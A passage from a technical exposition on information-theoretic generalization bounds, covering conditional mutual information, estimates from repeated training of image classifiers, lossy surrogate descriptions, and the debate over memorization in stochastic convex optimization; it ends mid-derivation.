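A single learner may still have too much entropy. Suppose it makes two errors on average among 20,000 examples. If the errors are spread evenly, the learner gets each example wrong with probability 1/10,000, so each prediction has an entropy of about 0.001 nats and the total is about 20 nats. If the errors are always among the same four examples, each wrong half the time, the total is 2.8 nats. The logarithm comes from rare errors that could occur on almost any example.

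Voting makes these rare errors even rarer. The five base learners train on examples from different pairs, so once we fix the shuffle, their errors at a given example are independent. One of the five trained on the part that contains the example's own pair, and we assume nothing about how often it errs. The vote is wrong only if at least three learners err, including at least two of the other four. If each of these four errs with probability p, the vote errs with probability at most 6p², because there are six ways to choose two learners from four. With p = 1/10,000, the total entropy falls from 20 nats to about 0.02. A vote of three wouldn't be enough, since it could fail with only one error among the other two.

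In general, some examples are harder than others, so Hanneke and Wang group them by the base learner's error probability, which is between 2^(−j) and twice that in the jth group. The expected number of errors limits this group to a constant times 2^j · n · r(n/5) examples. After the vote, each of them has an entropy of at most a constant times j · 4^(−j), so the group's total entropy is at most a constant times j · 2^(−j) · n · r(n/5). The factors j · 2^(−j) add up to 1/2 + 1/2 + 3/8 + 1/4 + …, which stays below 2 however many groups there are. Without the vote, the entropy per example would shrink only as j · 2^(−j), too slowly to offset the growth in group size.

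The proof shows that an information bound can express the base learner's error guarantee without an extra logarithmic factor. Because it starts from that guarantee, it doesn't give a new explanation of why an error of order d/n is possible.

The constant makes the theorem useless for numerical bounds. If the base learner has an error of at most d/m, the limit is 9,600d bits. For n = 10,000 and d = 1, this is barely below the maximum of 10,000 bits, while counting gives about 16 bits. The new limit is smaller than the counting bound only when n/d exceeds roughly 2⁹⁶⁰⁰. A factor of four in the constant is avoidable by symmetry, because the proof counts hard examples in four parts of the data when it needs only one. Hanneke and Wang also prove a version that averages over supersamples, which is enough for R. In that version a vote of three is enough and the limit is 576d bits, but this is still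 smaller than the counting bound only when n/d is above about 2⁵⁷⁴.

### Which learners the limits cover

The theorem settles the question for predictions, but not for whole models. Hanneke and Wang say it remains open whether every class has a learner with a CMI of order d. Such a learner would have to be improper, meaning it can return rules from outside the class, because the 2021 refutation rules out proper ones. A limit on e-CMI doesn't imply a limit on CMI, since a model can contain information that never affects its losses, as the perverse threshold learner's model does.

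The theorem also concerns a specially designed learner. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* proves that the e-CMI is at most d ln(6n) nats for every learner that returns rules from the class, including every empirical risk minimizer, so the general guarantee is still logarithmic in n. A guarantee of order d for all these learners is impossible, because the refutation applies to e-CMI as well as CMI.

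Fitting the training data perfectly guarantees nothing if the learner can return any rule. The 2021 paper gives the example of a learner that, much like the one that memorized coin-flip labels, repeats the correct label for each training input and predicts 1 everywhere else. With evenly spread inputs, a true threshold at 0.5 and n = 10,000, its e-CMI is again about 5,200 nats, even though the true rule belongs to a class with d = 1.

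## Measuring the information in predictions of trained networks

Counting labelings gives no useful bound on the generalization gap of a neural network that can fit any labels. The predictions of such a network may still reveal little about which examples it trained on. We can test this by training the network many times on different halves of the same supersample and seeing how its predictions change. Researchers began doing this with image classifiers in 2021. In one experiment with photographs, the resulting bound was 16% when the actual gap was 5%.

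### From the selector to the losses

Training turns the selector J into a set of weights. The weights determine the predictions on the 2n supersample examples, the predictions and the true labels determine the losses, and the losses determine the difference between the two losses in each pair. If we hold the supersample fixed, each stage depends on J only through the stage before it. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, says that processing a signal can't add information about its source. It follows that

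CMI ≥ f-CMI ≥ e-CMI ≥ ld-CMI

These quantities measure how much information about J the weights, the predictions, the losses and the loss differences give an observer who has the supersample. Steinke and Zakynthinou's work on CMI included an early form of e-CMI, which Hellström and Durisi (2022) developed further in *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI*. Wang and Mao (2023) introduced ld-CMI in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples*.

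Each step in the chain can remove information unrelated to the generalization gap, and the first step usually removes the most. With a fixed random seed, training is deterministic, and almost every selector leads to slightly different weights. CMI is then close to its maximum of n ln 2 nats, so the bound √(2·CMI/n) is about 1.18 however well the network generalizes.

The next two steps matter less, but they can also help. Suppose a network classifies a blurred photograph of a truck as a car if the photograph was in the training set and as a ship if it wasn't. The prediction reveals the coin toss for that pair, but the loss doesn't, because it is 1 either way. Or suppose that training on one member of a pair makes the network right about both, and training on the other makes it wrong about both. The losses then reveal the coin toss, but their difference is always zero, so the pair contributes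 nothing to the gap. With ten classes, a pair has 100 possible combinations of predictions, four combinations of losses and three loss differences.

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that every bound stated with e-CMI also holds with f-CMI, since f-CMI is at least as large. The same is true of each larger quantity in the chain, so the smallest quantities give the tightest bounds.

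### Observers who know less

All four quantities assume an observer who has the whole supersample, whereas the rate R assumes one who has only the true labels. To compare R with f-CMI, let F be the predictions, X the inputs and Y the labels. The selector is independent of X and Y, so adding them to what the observer sees is the same as giving them in advance:

R = I(J; F | Y) = I(J; F, Y)

f-CMI = I(J; F | X, Y) = I(J; F, X, Y)

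The second line includes everything in the first plus the inputs, so f-CMI can't be smaller than R. The difference is I(J; X | F, Y), the information the inputs add about J given the predictions and labels.

That difference can loosen the bound without reflecting any generalization gap. For example, a learner might train on one record from a single pair of weather records whose labels are coin flips, and look only at the last digit of that record's pressure reading. If the digit is even, it forecasts rain for every day, and otherwise it forecasts dry weather. An observer without the readings sees two identical forecasts and learns nothing about the selector, so R is zero. Someone who has the readings can identify the training record whenever one last digit is even and the other odd, which happens half the time. The f-CMI is therefore ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats and the bound on the gap is 0.83, although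 the learner's expected gap is zero.

Wang and Mao also remove the labels. They bound the gap by the information a loss difference gives to someone who has seen none of the examples. By the argument above, this information is never more than the corresponding ld-CMI. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to remove unnecessary conditions from a family of bounds.

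### One pair at a time

We can't estimate f-CMI for all 2n predictions together. With 4,000 training examples there are 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible selectors, so in 30 training runs no selector will occur twice, and the full list of predictions will hardly ever repeat either. A plug-in estimator treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. If every list of predictions occurs once, with its own selector, the list appears to identify the selector, and the estimate is exactly ln 30 ≈ 3.4 nats for any learner. The true value for the learner that memorized coin-flip labels is about 2,080 nats. Using the estimate instead would give a bound of √(2 · 3.4/4,000), or about 4%, on that learner's gap, which is actually 50%.

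Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid this problem with a bound that treats the pairs separately:

expected gap ≤ (1/n) Σ E[√(2Iᵢ)]

Here Iᵢ is the information that the two predictions in pair i give about that pair's coin toss, for a given supersample, and E averages over supersamples. The proof applies the earlier change of distribution to a single pair. In a binary problem, each Iᵢ involves only four combinations of predictions and two outcomes of the coin, so we can estimate it by counting how often each case occurs in a few dozen runs.

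Estimating the pairs separately doesn't weaken the bound. The n values Iᵢ add up to at most the joint information because the coin tosses are independent, and the average of their square roots is at most the square root of their average, so the bound is never above √(2·f-CMI/n). Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that grouping the pairs into larger sets never tightens the bound, so treating each pair separately gives the tightest version, which is also the easiest to compute.

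### Estimation by repeated training

We start with 2n labeled examples from a real data set, arranged in n pairs. We toss a coin to select one example from each pair, train the network on the n selected examples, and record its predictions on all 2n. Then we toss the coins again and retrain from scratch, perhaps 30 times in all. For each pair, we count how often each combination of predictions occurred with each outcome of the coin, and calculate Iᵢ from these frequencies. Finally, we average √(2Iᵢ) over the pairs, and repeat the procedure with a few other supersamples. To estimate e-CMI or ld-CMI, we record losses or loss differences instead of predictions.

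With five supersamples and 30 selectors for each, each training set size requires 150 training runs. Harutyunyan and colleagues' experiments took two to three days on four computers with four graphics processors each. The procedure also needs twice as many labeled examples as the network trains on, and someone who had them would usually train on all of them.

The estimates are too high on average when the true information is small. Hellström and Durisi say this happens because mutual information can't be negative, so chance fluctuations around zero don't cancel. Suppose a network's predictions on a pair vary between two equally likely combinations for reasons unrelated to the selector. The true Iᵢ is zero, but with 30 runs the pair adds about 0.15 to the average on the right-hand side of the bound. With four equally likely combinations, it adds about 0.29. The excess is inversely proportional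 to the square root of the number of runs, so reducing 0.15 to 0.015 would take 3,000 runs per supersample. Pairs on which the predictions never change add zero, which is why the method works best for accurate classifiers.

### The experiments of 2021 to 2023

Three groups used nearly the same two set-ups. In one, they trained networks to tell 4s from 9s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the other, they took ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained on a larger image collection, and trained it further on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

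| Experiment | Network | Training examples | Supersamples × selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Harutyunyan and colleagues | 4 convolutional layers, about 200,000 weights | 75, 250, 1,000 and 4,000 | 5 × 30 |
| MNIST, Hellström and Durisi | the same | the same | 5 × 30 |
| CIFAR-10, Harutyunyan and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 | 1 × 40 |
| CIFAR-10, Hellström and Durisi | ResNet-50 | the same | 2 × 40 |

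On the digits, Harutyunyan and colleagues obtained an informative bound with only 75 training examples. Making every layer four times wider raised the number of weights to about three million but left the results largely unchanged. The wider network's gap was about 1% with 4,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the bound was about three times the gap at every training size. With 20,000 examples, the gap was 5% and the bound was 16%, but these two figures come from a single supersample, so they don't show how much the result varies between supersamples.

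Much of the difference between 5% and 16% comes from the square root. Suppose a network makes no mistakes on its training data and gets each ghost example wrong with probability p. Each pair contributes p ln 2 nats, and the bound is √(2p ln 2) ≈ 1.18√p. For p = 5%, this is 26%. If all the errors fall in one third of the pairs, where p is 15%, the bound drops to 15% because the other pairs contribute nothing. The bound comes closer to the gap as a network's errors concentrate on a few difficult images.

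Harutyunyan and colleagues also compared their bound with one that uses information in the weights. Such a bound requires randomness in training, so they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to every weight update. On CIFAR-10 with 20,000 examples, after one pass through the data, the gap was about 2%, the f-CMI bound about 10% and the weight-based bound about 45%. On the digits, the weight-based bound was tighter for the first 12 passes but later grew very large, while the f-CMI bound closely followed the gap. The f-CMI bound was loose early on, when the gap was tiny. They connect this looseness with membership attacks, which can sometimes reveal from predictions alone whether an example was in the training set, even when the network generalizes well.

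Hellström and Durisi replaced predictions with losses. This did not change the information on the digits, because e-CMI equals f-CMI for binary labels. Their results there improved because they used a better formula for turning information into error. Let B be the average of the Iᵢ. They prove that B is at least the KL divergence from a coin whose bias is the training error to a coin whose bias is halfway between the training error and the population error. If the training error is always zero, the population error is at most B/ln 2. The table compares the formulas for B = 0.02 nats, with the same information in every pair.

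| Formula | Limit on population error with no training errors | Limit with 1% training error |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 20% | 21% |
| KL divergence from the halfway coin | 4.0% | 7.9% |
| B/ln 2 | 2.9% | does not apply |

The networks trained on 75, 250 and 1,000 digits fitted their training data perfectly, and B/ln 2 gave them the tightest bound. Some of those trained on 4,000 digits made training errors, which ruled out this formula. On both data sets, the KL formula gave a much tighter bound than the square-root formula.

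In another test, Hellström and Durisi replaced half or all of the digit labels with labels chosen by coin flip. The networks still reached zero or nearly zero training error, which they could only do by memorizing when all the labels were random. The bounds gave reasonable estimates of the error on new data, whereas earlier published bounds for random labels were too large to rule out any error rate.

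Wang and Mao tested their bounds on the same image tasks and on artificial data, where a linear classifier had to separate clouds of points. Training it takes so little compute that they could repeat each experiment 5,000 times with a fresh supersample and selector. When the clouds didn't overlap, the formulas without a square root were the tightest. With ten overlapping classes, only the bound that used loss differences and assumed an observer without the supersample stayed below 1 at every training size. Loss differences don't work in the formulas that are sharp at low error rates, because those formulas give training errors and ghost errors different weights, and a difference doesn't contain enough information to do that. For these formulas, Wang and Mao instead used the information in one loss from each pair and added a term for how much the losses vary. The results improved on the KL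 formula for both image data sets.

### Information that equals the gap

If a network always fits its training data, the loss differences determine the expected gap exactly. An observer who sees the loss difference for one pair, but not the examples, can tell from a mistake how the pair's coin landed, as we saw for learners with no training errors. This provides ln 2 nats of information. If the difference is zero, the observer learns nothing, because a zero is equally likely for both outcomes of the coin. The average information is therefore ln 2 times the probability of a ghost error. Wang and Mao show that dividing the average over all pairs by ln 2 gives the population error. A population error of 2% corresponds to 0.0139 nats.

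Lu and colleagues prove a similar identity for networks that do make training errors, provided the learner ignores the order of its examples. This time the observer sees a single loss and tries to tell whether it belongs to a training or a ghost example. If the training error is 1% and the population error is 6%, the loss carries an average of 0.0102 nats of information about which it is. This is half of h_D(0.06, 0.01), the function from the bound for the shuffle with T. If we know the information and the training error, we can solve for the population error and recover the 6%.

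Measuring the information in predictions has little practical use as a guarantee, because with a labeled ghost sample, counting the mistakes gives the generalization gap directly. The 40 training runs on CIFAR-10 produced 40 direct measurements of the gap, and their average, 5%, is a better estimate than an upper bound of 16%.

The experiments are more useful as a test of the explanation. They show that the predictions of ordinary trained networks can contain little enough information about the selector to account for a small generalization gap, even when the networks could have memorized all their training data. When Hellström and Durisi varied the learning rate, width and depth of the digit network, the bounds were highest and lowest at the settings with the highest and lowest test errors. But the networks were small, and retraining a large language model dozens of times to measure this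 information would be extremely expensive.

### Leaving out one example or many

The supersample doesn't have to contain as many ghost examples as training examples. In the leave-one-out setting, it has n + 1 examples, and the selector picks the one that the learner doesn't see. There are then only n + 1 possible selectors instead of 2ⁿ, which simplifies exact calculations. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound is

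expected gap ≤ ((n + 1)/n) · √(½ · I(weights; selector | supersample))

Lu and colleagues give a simple example in which the supersample bound is far larger than the gap it bounds. The data are n tosses of a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.4, the learner returns their average, and the loss is the squared distance between this average and a new toss. The expected gap is 2 · 0.4 · 0.6/n, or 0.0048 for 100 tosses. An observer who has all n + 1 tosses can find the one that was left out by subtracting the learner's total from the full total. This reveals about 0.67 nats, the entropy of one toss, however large n is, so the bound approaches 0.58 instead of zero as n grows. An older bound without a supersample uses the mutual information between the average and one training toss. It is about 0.05 for 100 tosses and continues to fall as n grows.

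Lu and colleagues connect the two by letting the supersample contain n training examples and m ghost examples, divided into blocks of equal size. With m = n, a single block gives the selector T, and n blocks of two give the selector J. With m = 1, we get the leave-one-out setting, and as m goes to infinity, the bounds approach those without a supersample. In the coin example, a larger m gives tighter bounds. The leave-one-out bound also begins to shrink as n grows if the observer has only one of the supersample's tosses, because the observer then can't subtract totals. The numerical examples are all small estimation problems of this kind, so the gain for neural networks is unknown.

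### What single pairs miss

Bounds that treat pairs separately limit the average gap over many training runs, but the gap in each run can be much larger than that average. Suppose the labels are binary and a learner tosses a fair coin, independent of the data, before training. On heads it labels every training example correctly, and on tails it labels them all incorrectly. It guesses at random on all other inputs. The gap is 0.5 on heads and −0.5 on tails, so its average is zero. Within any single pair, the two losses are distributed like independent coin tosses, whichever example the learner trained on. Every Iᵢ is therefore zero, which correctly bounds the average gap even though the gap in every run has magnitude 0.5.

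Harutyunyan's dissertation has a chapter on the limits of bounds that use one example at a time. Hellström and Durisi cite a 2022 proof by Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan that high-probability bounds of this kind are typically loose. Hellström and Durisi's own high-probability bounds use the losses on the entire supersample. The bound by Harutyunyan and colleagues on the average squared gap, (8/n)(f-CMI + 2), also uses the entire supersample. Repeated training can't measure the joint information that these bounds require.

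Looking at two pairs together is enough to expose the learner with the coin. Its two training losses are always equal, so the four losses give ¾ ln 2 ≈ 0.52 nats about the two selector tosses. In general, squaring the difference between the ghost error and the training error produces a sum of products, each of which involves at most two pairs. If Iᵢₖ is the information that the loss differences of pairs i and k give about their two coin tosses, the earlier argument yields

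average squared difference ≤ 1/n + average of √(2Iᵢₖ) over all i ≠ k

For the learner with the coin, Iᵢₖ is ¼ ln 2 ≈ 0.17 nats, and with many examples the bound on the generalization gap is about 0.59. The true gap is 0.25. Iᵢₖ is harder to estimate than Iᵢ because two loss differences and two coin tosses have 36 possible combinations, too many for 30 runs.

### Factual errors in language models

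*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo et al., 2026) applies the same kind of information to false statements by language models. In its simplest setting, the selector marks which of many plausible claims are true. The true claims are rare and follow no pattern, and the model trains on all the true ones. It then gives every claim a confidence score and accepts those above a threshold. Here, scores that contain little information about the selector are harmful, because the model can't tell facts from falsehoods. If the scores contain at most b nats per fact and the model accepts every true claim, it must accept at least a fraction e^(−b) of the false ones. With 3 nats per fact, that is 5%, or about 18 of the 364 wrong dates for someone's birthday. Accepting only one wrong date takes about 5.9 nats, which is roughly the information in the date itself. A stricter threshold that accepts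 only half of the true claims lowers the minimum from 5% to 0.06%, but no threshold that accepts a fixed share of the facts can lower it to zero.

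## Lossy descriptions

An image classifier outputs one of finitely many labels, but many other models output real numbers, such as a forecast temperature or a probability of rain, and an exact description of a real number can be infinitely long. Each binary digit of a number between 0 and 1 halves the interval in which it can lie, but no finite number of digits shrinks that interval to a point. A deterministic model's outputs on given inputs are fixed numbers, and a prior spread smoothly over a continuous range gives any exact list of them probability zero, so the KL divergence is also infinite.

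Computers round their numbers, so the description is finite, but it can still be too long. With 10,000 training examples, 20,000 outputs at 32 bits each take about 440,000 nats, and the bound is useless above 5,000 nats. Even with the best symmetric prior, if the later digits of the outputs vary with the selector, R can come close to its maximum of n ln 2 nats (about 6,900 here), which still leaves the bound useless.

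The solution is to describe the outputs approximately and add the resulting error to the bound.

### Rate and distortion

Rate-distortion theory is the branch of information theory that studies approximate descriptions. A distortion measure assigns a penalty to each pair of an object and its approximation. The rate-distortion function gives the lowest rate at which the average penalty can stay within a chosen limit. Formally, it is the smallest mutual information between the object and its approximation, over all ways of producing the approximation that meet this limit.

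Suppose we want to describe a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To get within 0.05 of it every time, we can cut the interval into ten equal parts and send the index of the part that contains it, which takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The receiver uses the midpoint of that part as the estimate. If the error only has to be 0.05 on average, five parts are enough, because the average distance to the midpoint is a quarter of a part's width. This takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits.

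Mutual information is easier to minimize than the length of an actual code, and *Single-shot lossy compression* (Kostina, 2026) bounds the gap between them for a single object. If every approximation must be within the limit and the smallest mutual information is I bits, then some rounding rule has an output entropy of at most I + log₂(I + 1) + 1.44 bits. For I = 1,000, this is at most 11.4 bits more than I. The proof uses a shared random list, like the one for network weights in the PAC-Bayes example, and the sender transmits the position of the first entry that is close enough.

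### A surrogate for the model

For generalization bounds, the relevant distortion is the change in the gap. Let W be the trained model and Ŵ a simplified version of it, called a surrogate. For instance, Ŵ could be W with rounded weights or added noise. It may depend on the training set, but not on the ghost data. The distortion criterion requires that

E[gap of W − gap of Ŵ] ≤ ε

Producing W and then simplifying it is itself a learning algorithm, so the lossless bound √(2R/n) applies to Ŵ. If R̂ is the rate for the surrogate's predictions, then

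expected gap of W ≤ √(2R̂/n) + ε

That completes the proof. Sefidgaran and colleagues state this result as a theorem, but their preprint has 1/n under the square root instead of 2/n. The smaller constant can't be right. Setting Ŵ = W and ε = 0 would give a bound of √(R/n), which fails for the learner that predicts "rain" on its training days and "dry" on all others. When it rains every day, that learner's gap is 1 and its rate is n ln 2, so the printed formula would limit the gap to 0.83, while the formula with 2/n limits it to 1.18.

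Suppose a model with continuous outputs predicts y as w·x, where x, y and the single weight w all lie between 0 and 1, and the loss is the absolute error. The lossless proof works for any loss between 0 and 1. The surrogate rounds w to the nearest of k evenly spaced values. This changes each loss by at most 1/(2k), so the gap changes by at most 1/k, and describing the surrogate's predictions takes at most ln k nats. The table shows the result for n = 10,000.

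| Values of k | Description in nats | √(2R̂/n) | ε | Limit on the expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.021 | 0.1 | 0.121 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.030 | 0.01 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.037 | 0.001 | 0.038 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.053 | 0.000001 | 0.053 |

The best choice is about 340 values, which gives a limit of 0.037. Beyond that, the longer description outweighs the benefit of extra precision. Any surrogate that meets the criterion gives a valid bound, so it need not be the best one.

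The criterion limits only an average, which is enough because of block coding. When the sender describes many data sets in one message, the codebook entry only has to match the real gap averaged over the block, so it may be far off on some data sets. A code for a single data set would have to meet the limit in the worst case. Errors can also cancel, so ε is zero if the surrogate's gap is too large by 0.1 on half of the data sets and too small by 0.1 on the other half. For bounds that hold with high probability on one data set, Sefidgaran and colleagues use a stricter criterion that averages the absolute difference.

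Like the ghost data, the surrogate exists only in the analysis. Users still get W at full precision, and the bound applies to W itself, not to a randomized version of it as in Langford's PAC-Bayes bounds. However, this approach requires showing that ε is small. In the example, this follows from the smoothness of the loss. It would be harder with the 0-1 loss, because a tiny change in an output can move it across the decision threshold.

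### Two clusters and one bit

Sefidgaran and colleagues illustrate the difference between exact and lossy descriptions with a function that sends inputs to two narrow clusters. The input x lies between 0 and 1. If x is below 0.5, the output is −1 + x/5, and otherwise it is 1 + x/5. The outputs therefore lie between −1 and −0.9 or between 1.1 and 1.2. Each output identifies its input exactly, so the mutual information between them is infinite. But one bit is enough to say which cluster an output belongs to. If the receiver uses the midpoints, −0.95 and 1.15, the error is never more than 0.05. (The mutual information between the input and this approximation is exactly one bit if the two halves of the interval are equally likely.)

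Researchers have observed such clustering inside trained networks, and some experiments suggest it is related to generalization. Exact mutual information doesn't measure it, because it is infinite whether the clusters are tight or loose.

Describing the outputs separately, at one bit each, still gives no useful bound, as with the threshold classifiers. But if the receiver has the inputs and knows that a single threshold separates the clusters, a joint description again takes only 9.9 nats for 10,000 training examples. The approximation avoids describing infinitely many digits, and the joint description removes most of the remaining length. Whether an error of 0.05 matters depends on how the rest of the model uses the output. If it uses only the sign, replacing each output with its cluster's midpoint changes no prediction, so ε is zero.

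### Convex problems with too much information

Lossy descriptions also answer a serious objection to information-based bounds, which comes from stochastic convex optimization. In these problems, the loss on each example is a convex function of the weights, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. If the weights and the slope of the loss are bounded, about 1/ε² examples are enough to learn a model whose population loss is within ε of the best possible. (From here on, ε is this excess loss unless it refers to a surrogate.) But Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) prove in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that for some of these problems, every learner this accurate has a CMI at least proportional to 1/ε². With 1/ε² examples, the information in the weights is then proportional to n, so the CMI bound doesn't shrink as n grows.

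Their result answers a question from a 2023 paper by Roi Livni, who had found a similar failure in an older bound based on how much information the weights contain about a single example.

In the construction, an example z is a vector of D numbers, each either 1/√D or −1/√D, so its length is 1. The model w is a vector of length at most 1, and the loss is −⟨w, z⟩, which is low when w and z point in similar directions. The signs in z are independent, but each position has its own bias toward plus or minus, which the learner has to discover. D is very large, at least on the order of n⁴ ln n in the published version of the theorem.

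The effect is easiest to see when all the biases are zero and the learner returns the average of its training examples, scaled to length 1. In so many dimensions, independent examples are almost perpendicular. For n = 10,000, the inner product of w with each training example is about 1/√n, or 0.01, while with a ghost example it is typically around three billionths. Anyone who has the model and the supersample can therefore pick out every training example, so the CMI is at its maximum of n ln 2. The actual gap is 0.01, but the CMI bound for this kind of loss is √(8·CMI/n), or 2.35, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 2.

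If the biases were zero, a learner could avoid the problem by ignoring the data and returning the zero vector, which would be as good as any other. Attias and colleagues choose the biases so that no accurate learner can do this. Treating the examples one at a time doesn't help, because it gives a bound of the same order. Adding a penalty on the length of w makes the loss strongly convex, but the CMI is still at least proportional to 1/ε.

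The result also rules out small Littlestone-Warmuth compression schemes for these problems. If a learner's output depends on only k saved examples, its CMI is at most k ln(2n), so k must grow at least in proportion to n/ln n.

### Projecting and rounding the weights

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, reply that the failure comes from describing the weights exactly. They replace w with a surrogate in three steps:

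1. They draw a random matrix Θ, independently of the data, and use it to project w from D dimensions down to d.
2. They set the projected weights to zero if their length exceeds a cutoff, and add random noise from a ball of radius ν. This is the quantization step.
3. They use Θ again to map the result back to D dimensions.

For the linear loss, one dimension is enough. With a cutoff of 1 and ν = 0.4, the noisy number always lies between −1.4 and 1.4, and the noise spreads it over an interval of width 0.8. It therefore carries at most ln(2.8/0.8) ≈ 1.25 nats of information about the selector, however large D is.

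One random number preserves almost nothing of w, so for any particular matrix the surrogate is a terrible copy of the model. But the criterion only concerns the average gap. Averaged over all random matrices, the inner product of two projected arrows equals the inner product of the original arrows, and the noise averages to zero. The surrogate's expected gap therefore differs from the model's only because of the cutoff. This difference is at most 2.63/√n, and the information term is at most 4.43/√n. The theorem rounds the sum up to

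expected gap ≤ 8/√n

when the weights and the slope of the loss are at most 1. For n = 10,000, the limit is 0.08 instead of 2.35. It holds for every learner and every data distribution in this problem.

The same bound applies to the strongly convex version, because the penalty on the length of w is the same for every example and cancels out of the gap. It also applies, up to a constant, to Livni's problem, where the loss is a squared distance. This expands into an inner product and two squared lengths, and only the inner product affects the expected gap.

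A shorter proof gives a better bound for these problems. The gap is the inner product of w with the difference between the average training example and the true average. The length of w is at most 1, and the expected length of the difference is at most 1/√n, so the expected gap is at most 1/√n, or 0.01 when n = 10,000. The information-based proof gives a bound eight times as large, and it uses a similar estimate of the same difference to control the distortion. It is useful because it shows that a CMI bound can have the right dependence on n, but the shorter proof already guarantees a small gap.

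Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi extend the method to losses that depend on the weights through one inner product but need not be convex. For these losses, they project to about √n dimensions, and the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4). They expect that a finer analysis could restore the rate of 1/√n.

They also use surrogates to study gradient descent within a random low-dimensional subspace. Bounds on the information in the weights usually rely on noise in the training updates and become infinite without it. The analysis therefore compares the real training run, which needs no noise, with a hypothetical run that adds noise at every step. If each update brings nearby weight settings closer together, the effect of early noise fades, and the two runs end near each other.

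### Does good generalization require memorization?

Attias and colleagues connect high CMI to memorization, which they define through a game. An adversary who knows the data distribution receives the trained model and one example, and must decide whether the example was in the training set. They prove that for every accurate learner in the linear problem, there is a distribution and an adversary that, with probability at least 1/3, identifies a number of training examples proportional to 1/ε². This can be a constant fraction of the training set. The probability that the adversary wrongly flags any of n fresh examples can be made arbitrarily small by taking D large enough. In the example with zero biases, the adversary only has to check whether a data point's inner product with w is closer to 0.01 or to 0.

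Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi prove that every learner in this problem has a surrogate that no adversary can exploit in this way and whose expected gap is nearly the same. If an adversary identifies a constant fraction of the surrogate's training data with some probability, it must wrongly flag at least one fresh example with at least the same probability. The guarantee takes effect only for large n. The surrogate uses 250 ln n dimensions to match the gap to within the order of 1/√n. For n = 10,000, its information is limited to about 3,000 nats, or 44% of the maximum. For n = 1,000,000, the limit is less than 1% of the maximum.

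They conclude that memorization is not necessary for good generalization. This is true if good generalization means a small gap, but a learner that ignores its data also has no gap and memorizes nothing. The surrogate doesn't contradict Attias and colleagues' theorem, which is about learners with a low population loss. As the 2025 paper explains, the theorem requires a model of length at most 1. The surrogate's squared length is roughly D/d, which grows at least as fast as n³.

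Another version of the result keeps the surrogate's population loss close to the model's. But the choice of projection there depends on the data distribution, and an adversary may still succeed under a different one. A learner doesn't know the distribution in advance, so the result doesn't show that an accurate learner can avoid memorizing.

### Information in the losses

Both sides of this dispute measure information in the weights. Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi point out that Attias and colleagues did not evaluate f-CMI or e-CMI, the corresponding quantities for predictions and losses, on their counterexample. Switching to exact losses wouldn't help in the case with zero biases. Each loss is the negative of an inner product, about −0.01 for a training example and almost exactly 0 for a ghost example, so the losses reveal the selector as completely as the weights do.

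An approximate description of the losses works much better in this case. If we round the losses to the nearest multiple of 0.1, they all become zero, and describing them takes no nats. Rounding changes each loss by at most 0.05, so the distortion is at most 0.1, which is also the bound on the gap. The actual distortion is 0.01, but using that figure would be circular because it is the gap itself.

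## Describing internal representations instead of predictions

A short description of a network's predictions can explain a small generalization gap, but it is a poor training target. With ten equally common classes, a network that labels every image a cat has a rate of zero and no expected gap, yet it gets 90% of its training images wrong. Adding the training error to the objective helps, but the same predictions must then be accurate and also have a short description, which Sefidgaran and colleagues consider unreasonable in practice.

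Their remedy is to penalize only the description length of the representations U that the network's encoder computes, and to let the decoder use them to fit the labels. A trade-off remains, because the penalty is smallest when the encoder gives every image the same representation, and then the decoder can't tell the images apart. Training therefore minimizes the prediction loss plus β times the penalty, and whoever trains the network has to choose β.

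### Swapping representations within a class

The proofs for predictions swap training examples with ghost examples, and each example keeps its label and prediction. This argument no longer works if the bound must hold for every decoder. The decoder is trained on the training set, so swapping a training example for a ghost example would generally produce a different decoder, and the description would have to cover the decoder too.

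Sefidgaran and colleagues solve this with type-III symmetry, which keeps the inputs, labels, encoder and decoder fixed and swaps only the representations of examples with the same label. Suppose the training set contains a photograph of a tabby and the ghost set one of a Siamese, both labeled "cat". We swap their representations. The decoder's only input is the representation, so the predictions swap too. Because the labels are equal, the swap can move a mistake from one data set to the other, but it can't create or remove one. Swapping the representations of a cat and a dog, however, could turn two correct predictions into two mistakes.

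A prior over the 2n representations has type-III symmetry if its probabilities don't change when we swap any representations that have the same label. The prior may depend on the inputs, the labels and even the trained encoder. For example, it could draw each representation independently from a bell-shaped distribution specific to its label. We may fit these distributions to the training data, because the prior still uses the same distribution for a training cat and a ghost cat.

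### The encoder bound

Let D be the expected KL divergence, in nats, between the encoder's distribution over the 2n representations and the prior. With K classes, every decoder satisfies

expected gap ≤ 2√((2D + K + 2)/n)

For n = 50,000 and K = 10, the bound is about 0.03 at D = 0 and about 0.40 at D = 1,000. It reaches 1 at about D = 6,200 nats, or 0.06 nats for each of the 100,000 training and ghost images. D is usually infinite for a deterministic encoder with continuous outputs. The theorem therefore also has a lossy version, which describes a noisy surrogate of the encoder and adds the distortion ε.

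The proof pairs each training example with a ghost example of the same class and applies the random-sign argument to the pairs. Two random samples rarely contain the same number of examples from each class, so some examples are left unpaired. With ten equally common classes, this happens to about 380 of the 50,000 training images, or 0.8%. The proof assumes the worst case for these, which accounts for the K + 2 and the factor of 2 in front.

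A small change makes this cheaper. The data sets have the same distribution before and after the change to the prior, so we can apply the Donsker–Varadhan inequality separately for each pair of data sets and average afterwards. The unpaired examples then add only their expected share:

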